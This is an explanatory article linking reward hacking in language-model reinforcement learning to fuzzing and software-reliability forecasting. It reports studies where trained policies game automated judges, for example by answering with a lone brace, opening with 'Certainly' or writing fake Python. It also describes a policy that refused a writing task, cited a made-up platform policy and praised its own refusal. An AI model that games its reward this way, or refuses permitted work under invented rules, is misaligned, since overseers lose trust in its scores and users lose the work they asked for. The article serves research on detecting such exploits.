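# How Fast Training Finds Exploits in an Automated Judge, and What Discovery Rates Reveal About Those That Remain

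## What does it mean for training to find a hole in an automated overseer?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, for instance to improve reasoning, coding and writing. Even a small run needs tens of thousands of scores, more than people can comfortably supply by hand, so the scores usually come from an automated overseer, or judge, which is a program or a second model. The model being trained is called the policy, and a single output sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

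Some judges are simple programs that compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. Others are language models that read the output and judge it. A common type, the reward model, learns from people's preferences to give a numerical score. All of these judges make mistakes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, examined a small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. The model was about 98% accurate on ordinary answers from the policy to be trained, but it also accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of 471 problems. A policy that learns to output "{" can therefore collect rewards without doing any mathematics, which researchers call reward hacking.

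### One training step

Lyu and colleagues used a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. At each step, the training program drew 32 problems and sampled eight answers to each, for a total of 256 rollouts. The judge scored each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and this score was the only reward. A run lasted 300 steps, or 76,800 rollouts.

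These verdicts change the policy through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does not need that network, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it usually needs many more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

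Suppose the judge rejects seven wrong answers to a hard problem but accepts the eighth, which is just "{". The average reward is 0.125. The brace gets an advantage of about +2.5 and each wrong answer gets about −0.35, so the updated policy is slightly more likely to answer with a brace. On an easy problem, suppose the judge accepts five correct answers and the brace, and rejects the other two. The brace gets about +0.5, the same as each correct answer. If all eight answers receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

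Each step moves the policy only a little. GRPO clips updates that would change an output's probability too much. The original version also penalizes KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one that training began with. Lyu and colleagues kept the clipping but dropped the penalty, so nothing in their runs pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

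### Bias, noise and holes

Only some of a judge's mistakes give training anything to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

CHERRL is a test environment in which researchers plant a known bias in a judge and train a policy against it. It divides the judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. True quality is what the designers want. Bias is whatever the judge adds for features of the output unrelated to quality, such as a particular word or a sentence of self-praise. Noise is the remaining error. Reward hacking is formally defined as a rise in average bias over the course of training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

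Random noise and systematic error differ in whether the policy can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that is independent of the prompt and the output, given whether the output is correct. Systematic error is a function of the prompt and the output, so a policy can learn to write a keyword that triggers it, whereas no choice of wording makes random noise more likely to favor the policy.

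Random noise in the judge's verdicts is mostly harmless. If the judge randomly accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap is 1 − a − b. With a 20% error rate in each direction, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and training still moves towards correct answers, only more slowly. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random errors sometimes lowered final accuracy as well, and that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were randomly flipped.

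Systematic errors in a checker affect training differently from random ones, as Egashira and colleagues showed by planting both kinds. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was exact apart from one deliberate fault. When the fault was random, training was slower but ended at a similar accuracy to clean training. When the checker passed any output containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stalled below what clean training reached. When the word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In another variant, the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one but not exact. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, then climbed to nearly 1 by about step 50. Random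 errors keep this rate constant, but under systematic errors it can rise during training even though the checker never changes, because the policy produces more and more of the outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

The direction of the error also matters. In the same experiments, a checker that systematically rejected some correct answers did little lasting damage, since the policy learned to avoid the format that triggered the rejection and then improved as usual. The dangerous case is systematic acceptance of wrong answers. A hole is therefore a class of outputs that the judge systematically accepts and a gold standard rejects. An exploit is an output that uses a hole to earn reward.

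The gold standard in this definition is a more trustworthy measure of quality that the researchers hide from the policy. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker that compared the final answer with the reference, and it agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so there the gold standard may be another language model, with holes of its own. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the trained policy was asked for at least 350 words on habits worth changing. The policy refused, cited a "platform policy" it had made up, wrote a marker announcing the end of the response, and then added a bracketed note praising the refusal as correct. Policies trained in this way scored well even with the gold-standard judge. A count of holes therefore includes only those that the chosen gold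 standard can expose.

### A blind search

GRPO belongs to a family of methods whose common core appears in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019). To estimate how the policy's parameters should change, these methods average the following quantity over sampled outputs y:

(f(y) − β) ∇ log p(y)

Here f(y) is the score, β is a baseline such as the group's average, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The formula uses the score without any information about how the judge produced it, so it works equally well with a unit test, a language model or a person pressing a button.

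The search is blind in the sense that no term in the update refers to a hole, or to the gap between the judge and the gold standard. An accepted brace is reinforced as much as an accepted proof in the same group. An output that never appears among the rollouts is not reinforced directly, though it may become slightly more likely if it resembles one that is. To study exploitation at all, Lyu and colleagues therefore had to mix examples of exploits into the correct answers on which they first fine-tuned the policy. They had looked for 14 known kinds of judge-fooling output in 174,760 responses from the untouched policy and found 19 instances. In control runs, where they first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers alone, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps.

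Another kind of training uses the judge's internal workings. If the judge is a neural network and the output is continuous, as an image is, training can compute the gradient, which describes how each small change to the output would alter the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) did this with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They sent gradients from a model that rates the beauty of pictures back through the generator's steps. Their method raised the beauty score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning algorithms they compared it with. The pictures improved at first, then became near-copies of one high-scoring image.

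This approach only works if the reward is differentiable or someone builds a differentiable stand-in for it, as the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes. Text makes this difficult because a language model picks each token from a fixed list, and that choice has no gradient. The usual workaround is to give the judge a weighted blend of tokens. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a technique called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to find out which parameters matter for safety. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses blended inputs to steer a model that writes by filling in masked positions.

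*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that training finds holes sooner when it uses gradients through the judge, because the gradients show directly how the reward changes with the output. This is plausible, but the 200-fold figure cannot settle it because it measures how fast the score rose, and part of the rise was real improvement. The language-model experiments of Lyu, Wang, Egashira and their colleagues all treat the judge as a black box, so they don't test it.

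### The comparison with fuzzing

Software testers have used a similar search since 1990. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software large numbers of random or mutated inputs and records any failure, such as a crash or a memory error. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. A project's maintainers supply build instructions and the functions to test, and OSS-Fuzz regularly rebuilds the project and fuzzes it, typically for about ten minutes a day. When an input triggers a fault, the service files a report with the date, the type of crash and the range of code versions in which the fault first appeared. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2025) analysed about 1.12 million of these sessions across 878 projects. Many of the bugs had been in the code before fuzzing began, and the detection rate was high in the early sessions.

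In fuzzing terms, the judge is the program under test, a hole is a bug, and an exploit is an input that crashes the program. The comparison is fair because both fuzzing and training draw a great many easily produced samples and get automatic feedback on every one. Both can also record when each fault first appeared, so one can plot discoveries against effort. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, joined the two fields by fuzzing reward checkers before any model trained on them. The search needed only repeated rewards, not the checker's source code. Within two queries it found an exploit in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on structured tool calls. However, Ray had put the bugs there on purpose, and the search drew from a fixed pool of templates, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly a search would find exploits in a judge that someone has tried to make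 sound.

The analogy is weaker in two other ways. Most current fuzzers use partial information about the program to favour inputs that reach code no earlier input has run, but GRPO has no such information about the judge. A fuzzer also relies on a crash detector separate from the program it attacks. In training, the faulty judge itself assigns the reward, so the exploit is invisible until someone checks the outputs against a gold standard.

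Fuzzing and training probably differ most in what happens after they find a hole. A fuzzer records the crash and keeps searching, whereas a policy that has found a high-reward exploit produces more of it, which crowds out other outputs. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues where exploitation occurred, only one or two of the 14 planted kinds of exploit ever took hold. A single training run is therefore a poor way to count a judge's holes.

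### Discovery and amplification

The comparison raises two questions. The first is how much training it takes before a policy exploits a hole. The second is how many holes are left after a search of a given length, and how likely the next sample is to hit one. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, raised the second question about fuzzing after meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. A security researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

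How fast training finds a hole depends on whether "finding" means discovery or amplification. Discovery happens when the policy first samples an exploit and the judge rewards it. Amplification happens as that exploit's share of the rollouts grows. To check their set-up, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer lacking the box in which the policy normally puts its final result. Exploitation set in at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such samples, whereas a fuzzer would have logged the fault at the first one.

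Studies of training mostly report the onset, the step at which exploitation passes a threshold that differs from study to study, so training has always been amplifying the exploit for some time before the onset. Wang and colleagues separate the "discoverability" of a bias from its "exploitability", but they measure discoverability by the onset, which comes only once the shortcut has reached a set share of the high-scoring outputs.

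Training can also find a hole without amplifying the behavior that exploits it. One of the faults Egashira and colleagues planted was a trigger that earned its false reward only half the time. Training did not amplify it because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, the trigger gained too little reward over the other answers in its group. A hole like that can occasionally give false reward throughout a run without showing in the reward curve, so a count of only the exploits that came to dominate will miss it.

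## How does bug discovery slow down during fuzzing?

A fuzzer only has to discover faults, not amplify them, so its progress is easier to model than that of a training run. Suppose a fuzzer keeps drawing random inputs in the same way, and the program it tests contains several faults. Each fault i has a hit probability p_i, the chance that a single input triggers it. One input misses the fault with probability 1 − p_i, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The chance that at least one of them has hit it is therefore 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of faults found after n inputs is the sum of these chances over all the faults:

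S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

The discovery curve is S(n) plotted against n. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) treats this sum as a problem about throwing balls into boxes. The same problem arises when an ecologist counts the species in a sample, or when someone samples rollouts from a fixed policy against a judge. For the policy, p_i is the chance that one rollout exploits hole i and the judge accepts it.

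### A worked example

A program might have five faults, with hit probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. After 10 inputs, the fuzzer would have a 65% chance of having found the most common fault, a 10% chance of having found the next and a 1% chance of having found the one after that. Over many repeated searches of this length, it would find an average of about 0.8 faults.

| Inputs | Expected faults found | Chance that the next input reveals a new fault |
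|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 in 22 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1 in 210 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.6 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1 in 2 billion |

Up to 10,000 inputs, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs finds about one more fault. A fault with hit probability p has about a 10% chance of being found after 0.1/p inputs and a 63% chance after 1/p, and is almost certain to be found after 10/p. The hit probabilities of these faults are a factor of ten apart, so running ten times as many inputs makes one more of them likely to be found. After 100,000 inputs, few faults are left to find, so the curve flattens permanently.

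Discovery slows because some faults are harder to hit than others. The fuzzer works as well at the end as at the beginning, but it tends to find the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. If all five faults had a hit probability of 0.01, the fuzzer would find, on average, 3.2 of them after 100 inputs and nearly all five after 500.

The last column of the table is the discovery probability, which equals Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n if each input triggers at most one fault. Testers don't know the hit probabilities, so they have to estimate the discovery probability from the record of finds alone, using estimators such as Good–Turing. Every term in the sum shrinks as n grows, so the expected rate of discovery can only fall. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* derives the same property for "static fuzzing", which requires that the program and the fuzzer stay the same, that no single bug crashes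 a large share of inputs, and that earlier finds have little influence on what the fuzzer tries next. Most modern fuzzers don't meet the last condition.

### The cost of one more bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discovery slows down in real fuzzers, using more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on the 25 programs in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each of which has at least one known vulnerability. They ran a second fuzzer, AFL, for at least 96 hours on six other programs, including the network analyzer Wireshark. They repeated each run 4, 10 or 20 times, depending on the set of programs.

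They express effort as a number of machines, but they simulated twice the machines by halving every timestamp in their logs instead of running one fuzzer on hundreds of machines. "Twice the machines" therefore means twice as many inputs per minute, with no time lost to coordination.

Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. LibFuzzer on one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the test suite, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. These data can't be used to test the rule, because doubling the machines was simulated by halving the timestamps, which guarantees the result. But the rule does follow from S(n), which depends only on how many inputs the fuzzer has tried.

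Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of finds, so finding new bugs at a steady rate would require exponentially more machines. They plotted the additional finds against the logarithm of the number of machines and fitted a straight line. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, the line accounted for more than 98% of the variation in both crashes and coverage (the amount of a program's code that the inputs have executed). For vulnerabilities in the test suite, it accounted for more than 97%.

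These fits are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. The OSS-Fuzz data span only an eightfold range of effort, and many slowing curves look straight on a logarithmic scale over that range. The vulnerability data span a 256-fold range, but LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so a run on one program could contribute at most one bug, and the counts show how many of the 25 programs had crashed. The evidence about repeated discoveries within a single program comes from coverage.

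Several programs also departed from the line. In the test suite, the fit for the audio library Vorbis fell below 95%. On three of AFL's six programs, the fuzzer's collection of useful inputs grew more slowly than the logarithm of effort. In Wireshark, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than the equivalent of eight. Böhme and Falk therefore state their law as an upper limit, saying that exponentially more inputs bring at most linearly more finds. Coverage of the XML library libxml2 exceeded even that limit for a while, when it rose suddenly. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to 90 days and found two straight stretches, each with a fit above 99%.

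To show what the law would mean for security, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding bugs. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. According to Böhme and Falk, an attacker who then ran the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical bug, and one with 250 million machines would find at most five.

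The figure of five follows from their law, because going from 2.5 million to 250 million machines is another hundredfold step, but the 15% does not. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%, of a hundredfold step. Since a hundredfold step yields five bugs, a doubling should yield about 0.75. That gives the attacker slightly better than even odds of finding at least one bug, though it still requires 2.5 million more machines.

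### Logarithmic growth and power laws

The shape of the discovery curve depends on how hit probabilities are distributed across the faults. After n inputs, a fuzzer has probably found most faults with hit probabilities well above 1/n and few of those well below it, so S(n) is roughly the number of faults with a hit probability of at least 1/n.

Suppose the faults are ranked from most to least likely, and each is a fixed fraction as likely as the one before. The number of faults with probability above 1/n then grows as the logarithm of n, as Gnedin and colleagues prove for an infinite list. The fuzzer finds one fault per tenfold increase in effort if each is a tenth as likely as the last, as in the worked example, and one per doubling if each is half as likely.

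Böhme and Falk simulated a similar spread to explain their results. They gave each fault a probability of 2^(−X) of being found by one machine in the time allowed, with X drawn uniformly between 0 and 32. With 1,000 faults, about 31 more become likely to be found each time the number of machines doubles, and the simulated curve was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They call this spread a power law, which is confusing because the number of faults found grows logarithmically.

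The number of faults found follows a power law when the hit probabilities fall more gently with rank. If the fault ranked j has a hit probability proportional to j^(−a), where a > 1, the number found grows as n^(1/a). When a = 2, it grows as the square root of n, so finding ten times as many faults takes a hundred times the effort.

The difference matters for extrapolation. Suppose a fuzzer has found 100 faults after a million inputs. If the number of faults grows with the square root of the number of inputs, the fuzzer will have found 1,000 after 100 million inputs. If it has instead found the same number of new faults with each tenfold increase in inputs since the start, it will have found about 133.

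Some evidence supports power laws in fuzzing. Zhao and Liu (2016), in *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, collected 4,000 crashes from 60,000 fuzzing runs on Linux programs and traced them to 363 distinct bugs. A few bugs caused a large share of the crashes, while most appeared only a few times. Fitting a power law to the ranked bugs gave a = 2.21 for the media program FFmpeg and a = 3.53 for the image tool jpegtran, which means the number of distinct bugs found grows as about n^0.45 and n^0.28. The fits are uncertain because nobody knows a bug's true rank while others remain undiscovered. The twentieth most common bug found might be the hundredth most common in the program.

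This exponent differs from the one that describes how the discovery rate falls. If the number of faults found grows as n^(1/a), the rate of new finds falls as n^(1/a − 1). *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the rate as R = C·n^(−α), where C sets the initial rate. It uses α values between 2 and 4 for fuzzers, taken from Zhao and Liu's work, and about 0.4 for people in bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. With these values, a fuzzer's discovery rate drops to practically zero within months, while people keep finding vulnerabilities for a decade.

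However, the range of 2 to 4 describes how hit probabilities fall with rank, so it should be converted before going into the formula for the rate. This gives an α between 0.5 and 0.75. The total number of faults found then keeps growing until none remain, so Lohn and Jackson's conclusion that fuzzers saturate does not follow.

The figure for people comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), which analyzed 35 bug bounty programs. After an initial surge, the typical discovery rate fell as t^(−0.40), so the total grew roughly as t^0.6. The fit explained 79% of the variation. The exceptions were Twitter, whose rate stayed almost constant, and the social network VKontakte, whose rate peaked months after launch. The paper likens this decline to an older law of software testing in which the discovery rate falls as 1/t, which corresponds to logarithmic growth. The two exponents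 are not directly comparable, though, because time is a poor measure of effort in a bug bounty, where researchers join and leave and each searches differently.

### What continuous fuzzing records look like

Böhme and Falk fuzzed fixed versions of programs. OSS-Fuzz tests programs while their developers keep changing them, and its bug discoveries look less regular. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues (2021) examined 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, filed between May 2016 and October 2020. They plotted the cumulative number of bugs for each project with more than 200. Many of the curves had long, nearly flat stretches broken by short bursts of rapid discovery, a pattern they call "punctuated equilibria". They identified this pattern from the plots and did not test whether chance alone would produce similar bursts.

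They also found a median of five days between the code change that introduced a bug and the report of it. The median was 0.6 days for bugs that crashed a program so often that they blocked further fuzzing, and 3.3 days for comparable bugs that did not block it. We would expect this from S(n), since faults with high hit probabilities should turn up first.

The survival times that Ding and Le Goues report appear to have a longer tail than the exponential distribution they describe. An exponential distribution with a median of five days would leave only about 280 of the 23,907 bugs undetected after 32 days. But the 2,829 reproducible timeouts, in which a program runs too long, had a median of 32 days, so about 1,400 of them took longer than that. A single exponential would fit if every bug had the same hit probability and the fuzzing effort were steady. A mixture of common and rare bugs produces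 a longer tail.

The larger study by Shirai and colleagues measured the share of projects in which a given session found at least one bug. The share was 36% in the first session and 20% in the second, and it first dropped below 5% in the 26th. After that it stayed close to a median of 2.19%, declining only slightly through more than 2,000 sessions. A power law passing through the values for the first and 26th sessions would have fallen to about 0.3% by the 2,000th.

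Code changes are a likely reason for this floor. If the code never changed, fewer and fewer undiscovered bugs would remain, but developers keep adding new ones, some of them easy to find. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributed 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. If developers add bugs at a steady rate, the discovery rate should eventually settle near the rate at which they add findable bugs.

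The smooth average is compatible with the bursts that Ding and Le Goues saw, because averaging over hundreds of projects hides bursts that happen at different times. The measure also counts a project once per session, whether the session found one bug or twenty.

### Why coverage feedback makes discovery uneven

If the probability of hitting each bug stays constant, the expected rate of discovery cannot rise. It can rise when the code changes, and also because of how most modern fuzzers search. Böhme (2023) explains the search with a program that crashes only on the input "bad!". A fuzzer that generates four random characters, each with 256 possible values, has a 1 in 256^4 chance of producing that input, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A mutational fuzzer changes existing inputs, known as seeds. If it has the seed "bad?" and replaces one random character with a random value, its chance is 1 in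 1,024.

Someone has to supply such a lucky seed unless the fuzzer can build one itself. Coverage-guided fuzzers build seeds by tracking which code each input executes. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) describes how the fuzzer slightly mutates a seed to make a new test. If the test reaches new code without causing an error, the fuzzer adds it to its seeds and can mutate it further.

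Suppose the program checks the four characters in order and stops at the first mismatch, and the fuzzer starts with "????". Changing one character cannot produce "bad!", so the crash has a hit probability of zero at first. But an input beginning with "b" passes the first check and runs a new piece of code, so the fuzzer keeps it. It can then reach "ba??", "bad?" and finally "bad!". If it picks evenly among its saved seeds, the four stages take an average of 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 attempts, or about 10,000 in total instead of 4.3 billion.

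Now suppose that ten other faults are in code that runs only after the first three characters match. Until the fuzzer saves "bad?", it has little or no chance of triggering any of them. Once it has that seed, all ten become reachable at once. The record of discoveries would then show a flat stretch followed by a burst.

Much of the advantage of this kind of search comes from saved seeds. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 coverage-guided fuzzers in parallel. When the fuzzers did not share seeds, adding more of them increased coverage hardly more than adding fuzzers that used no feedback.

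Bug discoveries in OSS-Fuzz also tend to coincide with changes in coverage. Shirai and colleagues report that coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, stayed the same in 21%, and fell in 28%. Among sessions that found none, it rose in 21%, stayed the same in 61%, and fell in 18%. The drops in sessions with a bug probably occurred because developers had just added a large amount of new code. New code can both introduce bugs and change coverage, so this association does not show that the fuzzer's own progress caused the finds.

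Ding and Le Goues say that the way OSS-Fuzz allocates computing power probably also makes bursts steeper and plateaus flatter. OSS-Fuzz gives more computing power to the parts of a program where fuzzers are currently reaching new code, so the search speeds up when it is already going well and slows down when it stalls.

The smooth curve can still hold over longer periods despite feedback. Microsoft reports that the same equation can describe fuzzers that learn from their finds if it counts clusters of 3 to 15 bugs instead of single bugs. The number of clusters found then grows smoothly on average, while the bugs arrive in batches.

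Training a policy also breaks the assumption of fixed hit probabilities, but the probabilities change in response to reward rather than coverage. They start to change with the first update, so S(n) can describe only the original policy.

Planted bugs can be easier for fuzzers to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with artificial bugs, using more than 83 CPU-years. The fuzzers found 132 of 133 planted bugs in one version of a tool that identifies file types. The programs also contained 50 natural bugs from public vulnerability reports, and the fuzzers found none of them. One likely reason is that the planted bugs were closer to the code that ordinary inputs execute. If the holes that researchers plant in judges are similarly easy to reach, experiments with them will overstate how quickly a search finds natural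 ones.

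## Can a record of past failures predict future ones?

Nobody knows the hit probability of a fault that has not yet appeared, so we cannot forecast from S(n) alone what more testing will find. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to get around this by fitting a curve to the times of past failures and extending it. They call these curves software reliability growth models because the program should fail less often as testers repair the faults they find. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) applied them at the computer maker Tandem to judge whether a release was ready to ship and how many faults customers would encounter. A developer might want similar estimates from a log of the exploits found in a judge.

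### Four growth models

The Jelinski–Moranda model, which *Software Reliability Theory* dates to 1972, assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, and that all of them are equally likely to cause a failure. It also assumes that testers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it causes one. Tian (2018), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives the failure rate before the i-th failure as

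z_i = φ(N − (i − 1))

where φ is the rate that each fault contributes. With 20 faults and φ = 0.05 per hour, the program fails about once an hour at first, and every repair takes 0.05 off the rate until no faults are left. Testers estimate N and φ from the gaps between failures. If the gaps do not lengthen enough, nothing in the record suggests that the supply of faults is shrinking, and the usual estimate of N can come out infinite, a problem that *Software models* tries to fix.

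Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, treated failures as random events scattered around an expected curve:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, a is the expected total, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault appears. The total is now random, with a finite average, but the faults are still equal in size and the repairs still perfect. S(n) has almost exactly this shape when every fault has the same hit probability. The expected number of remaining faults has a fixed half-life, which is about three weeks if b is 0.23 per week.

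The Musa–Okumoto model has no limit on the number of faults:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ0θt)

The program starts with a failure rate of λ0, and each repair cuts the rate by the same percentage, set by θ (about 10% when θ = 0.1). Early repairs therefore lower the rate by much more in absolute terms than late ones, as if testers found the biggest faults first. The rate falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total number of failures grows without limit. Wood points out that no real program contains infinitely many faults, but assuming so may matter little if developers rewrite the code long before they have found them all.

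The Littlewood–Verrall model describes the gaps between failures rather than counting faults. It draws a failure rate for each gap at random from a distribution that shifts towards lower rates as repairs accumulate. In this model a repair usually helps, but it may do nothing or make the program worse. The other three models leave out that possibility.

### Why a good fit is not a good forecast

Suppose a team has found m(t) = 10 ln(1 + t) faults after t weeks. This is a Musa–Okumoto curve with λ0 = 10 and θ = 0.1. A Goel–Okumoto curve with a ≈ 26.6 and b ≈ 0.23 passes through the same points at weeks 4 and 10.

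| Week | Musa–Okumoto | Goel–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 7 | 20.8 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 20 | 30.4 | 26.3 |
| 100 | 46.2 | 26.6 |

The curves stay within 1.5 faults of each other for the first ten weeks. A count of 24 typically varies by about five through chance alone, so the team could not tell from its record which curve was right. Yet the Goel–Okumoto curve predicts about 2.6 more faults, however long testing continues, while the logarithmic curve predicts about 22 more by week 100.

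The two forecasts differ because most later failures will come from faults too rare to have shown up in ten weeks, and a curve fitted to the common faults can only extrapolate how many rare ones there are.

There is also a mathematical reason not to trust any one curve. *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991), which draws on work with Ariela Sofer, builds on an earlier proof about programs in steady, random use whose testers repair every fault perfectly. The expected failure rate of such a program must fall, the fall must slow down, the slowing must slow down too, and so on. But almost any curve with this property can occur, given the right mixture of faults, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one family of curves to another.

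Sofer and Miller then measured how far forecasts miss when the wrong curve is chosen. They simulated failures from 16 known curves, each scaled to produce an average of 40 failures during testing, and repeated the simulation 400 times for each curve. They fitted exponential (Goel–Okumoto), logarithmic (Musa–Okumoto) and power-law curves to the simulated failures and used them to forecast failures in a further period a quarter as long. In one case where the true curve was logarithmic, the exponential curve predicted an average of 0.18 failures instead of 1.62, which is 89% too few. In one case where the true curve was exponential, the logarithmic curve predicted 2.48 instead of 0.12, which is 1,921% too many.

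Using the best-fitting of the three curves worked much better, with average errors between −13% and +74%. But the true curve was always one of the three, and real testers can't be sure their candidates include it.

### Forecasts for real programs

Wood fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to weekly fault counts from four Tandem releases and compared the forecasts with the number of faults found in the first year after testing.

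| Release | Faults found in the year after testing | Faults forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

Three of the forecasts are very accurate. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, which probably explains why so few of its faults appeared. Wood later combined it with the very similar Release 3 and predicted 33 faults for the two together, against 28 found. For Release 4, Wood added test hours from other groups that had been reporting faults. Wood says the need for these changes was evident during testing, not just in hindsight, but the good forecasts still did not all come from one fixed procedure.

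Other models made very different predictions from the same data. Tandem had found 100 faults in Release 1 by the end of testing, and the final count after a year was 134. The Goel–Okumoto curve predicted a total of 133. A variant that assumes a slow start to testing predicted 102, and the Pareto model, which allows for faults of different sizes, predicted 462. The Goel–Okumoto prediction was the closest, even though the model makes an unrealistic assumption about fault size. The Pareto prediction might be less wrong than it looks, since a program could contain hundreds of faults too rare to appear within a year, but Tandem's data can't show whether Release 1 did.

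The measure of effort mattered as much as the choice of curve. In week 15 of testing Release 4, the Goel–Okumoto curve predicted a total of 48 faults when Wood measured time by computer running time, and 457 when he used calendar time. The actual total after a year was 51. Even with running time, forecasts usually didn't stabilize until about 60% of the way through testing, and the 90% confidence interval was often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining faults.

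Miller and Peter Keiller tried a larger set of 20 programs. They fitted curves to the first part of each failure record and predicted how many failures the rest would contain. Halfway through one record, the logarithmic curve predicted 13 more failures, but 37 occurred. For another, it predicted about 12, but three occurred. The logarithmic curve came within a third of the right number for about half the programs. They found many of the models useful where only moderate reliability was needed, but could not strongly recommend any of them.

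Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, agree that nobody can pick the right model in advance. They are more hopeful about picking it during testing, because testers can compare each model's earlier forecasts with what happened next in the same program. This works only if the future resembles the past, so the tests must represent how people will use the program. A forecast for one group of users may be wrong for another.

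### Unequal faults and the value of a repair

The assumption that all faults are equal fails badly in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite data that Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Software that runs on thousands of machines can quickly accumulate 5,000 years of use, so these faults do turn up, but any one user is unlikely to encounter a particular one.

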